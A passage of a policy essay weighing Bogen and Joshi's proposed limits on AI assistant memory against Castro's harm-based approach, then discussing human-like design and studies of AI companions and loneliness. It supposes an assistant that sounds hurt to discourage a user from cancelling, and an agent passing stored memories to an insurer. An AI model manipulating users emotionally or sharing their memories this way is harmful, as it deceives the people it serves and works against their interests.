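Bogen and Joshi want limits on use before anything goes wrong, while ITIF would mostly act on demonstrable harm. Waiting for harm works badly in the insurance case, because the user sees a list of plans and can't know that a better one is missing. To prove the harm, an investigator would need a record of which memories the agent sent and what the insurer did with them. Even a regulator that followed Castro's principle would therefore need something like the provenance that Bogen and Joshi propose.

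Castro's worry about usefulness applies more strongly to the limits themselves. A diabetic user probably wants health information to influence their shopping, and a developer afraid of breaking a rule might block that use. Bogen and Joshi distinguish between related memories and categories to avoid this problem, but they don't demonstrate a system that makes the distinction reliably. The GDPR studies Castro cites concern data rules in general. Neither side has measured how much a well-designed limit would reduce usefulness.

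### When AI seems to care

Castro writes that using an assistant with memory increasingly resembles "familiar interactions with a close partner", which he considers a benefit. Joshi is more wary. She told Siegel Family Endowment that people report finding AI systems more useful when they seem human and fit their preferences. But a company could use the same emotional and behavioural cues to manipulate or deceive people. For example, its assistant could sound hurt to discourage a user from cancelling a subscription.

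Memory could make this worse, because the system may store what people tell it. Zaman and Hoque argue, based on earlier research, that a warm and attentive style leads people to treat a chatbot as a confidant and tell it more. Their own study didn't test whether the style caused the disclosures.

In the interview, Joshi calls for open discussion of human-like design while the norms are still forming, with a focus on what strengthens people's relationships with each other, but she proposes no rule. She says that thoughtful experts, including people on her own teams, hold "valid, well-considered disagreements" about how to approach it, and that some things that seem unsettling now may come to seem ordinary. Her position is reasonable for an unsettled subject, but it gives developers much less guidance than her article on memory does. For example, she doesn't say whether an assistant should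 ever tell a user that it missed them.

Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that the polling company Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey can't show that AI caused it. Lonely people may be more likely to turn to AI, or something else, such as a recent move, may explain both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most young people who use AI companions evidently have human friends too.

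A randomized experiment provides more direct evidence of causation, although it concerned general AI use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect, and that group also reported seeing more people in person. Emotional state and wider well-being did not change significantly. Participants knew how long they had to abstain and rated their own loneliness, so their expectations may have influenced the result.

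Most of them had used ChatGPT for practical work, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without it they had asked friends, family or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked AI. If that explains the fall in loneliness, limits on emotional manipulation would address only part of Joshi's concern about human relationships, because people can still ask an assistant with no personality instead of a colleague.
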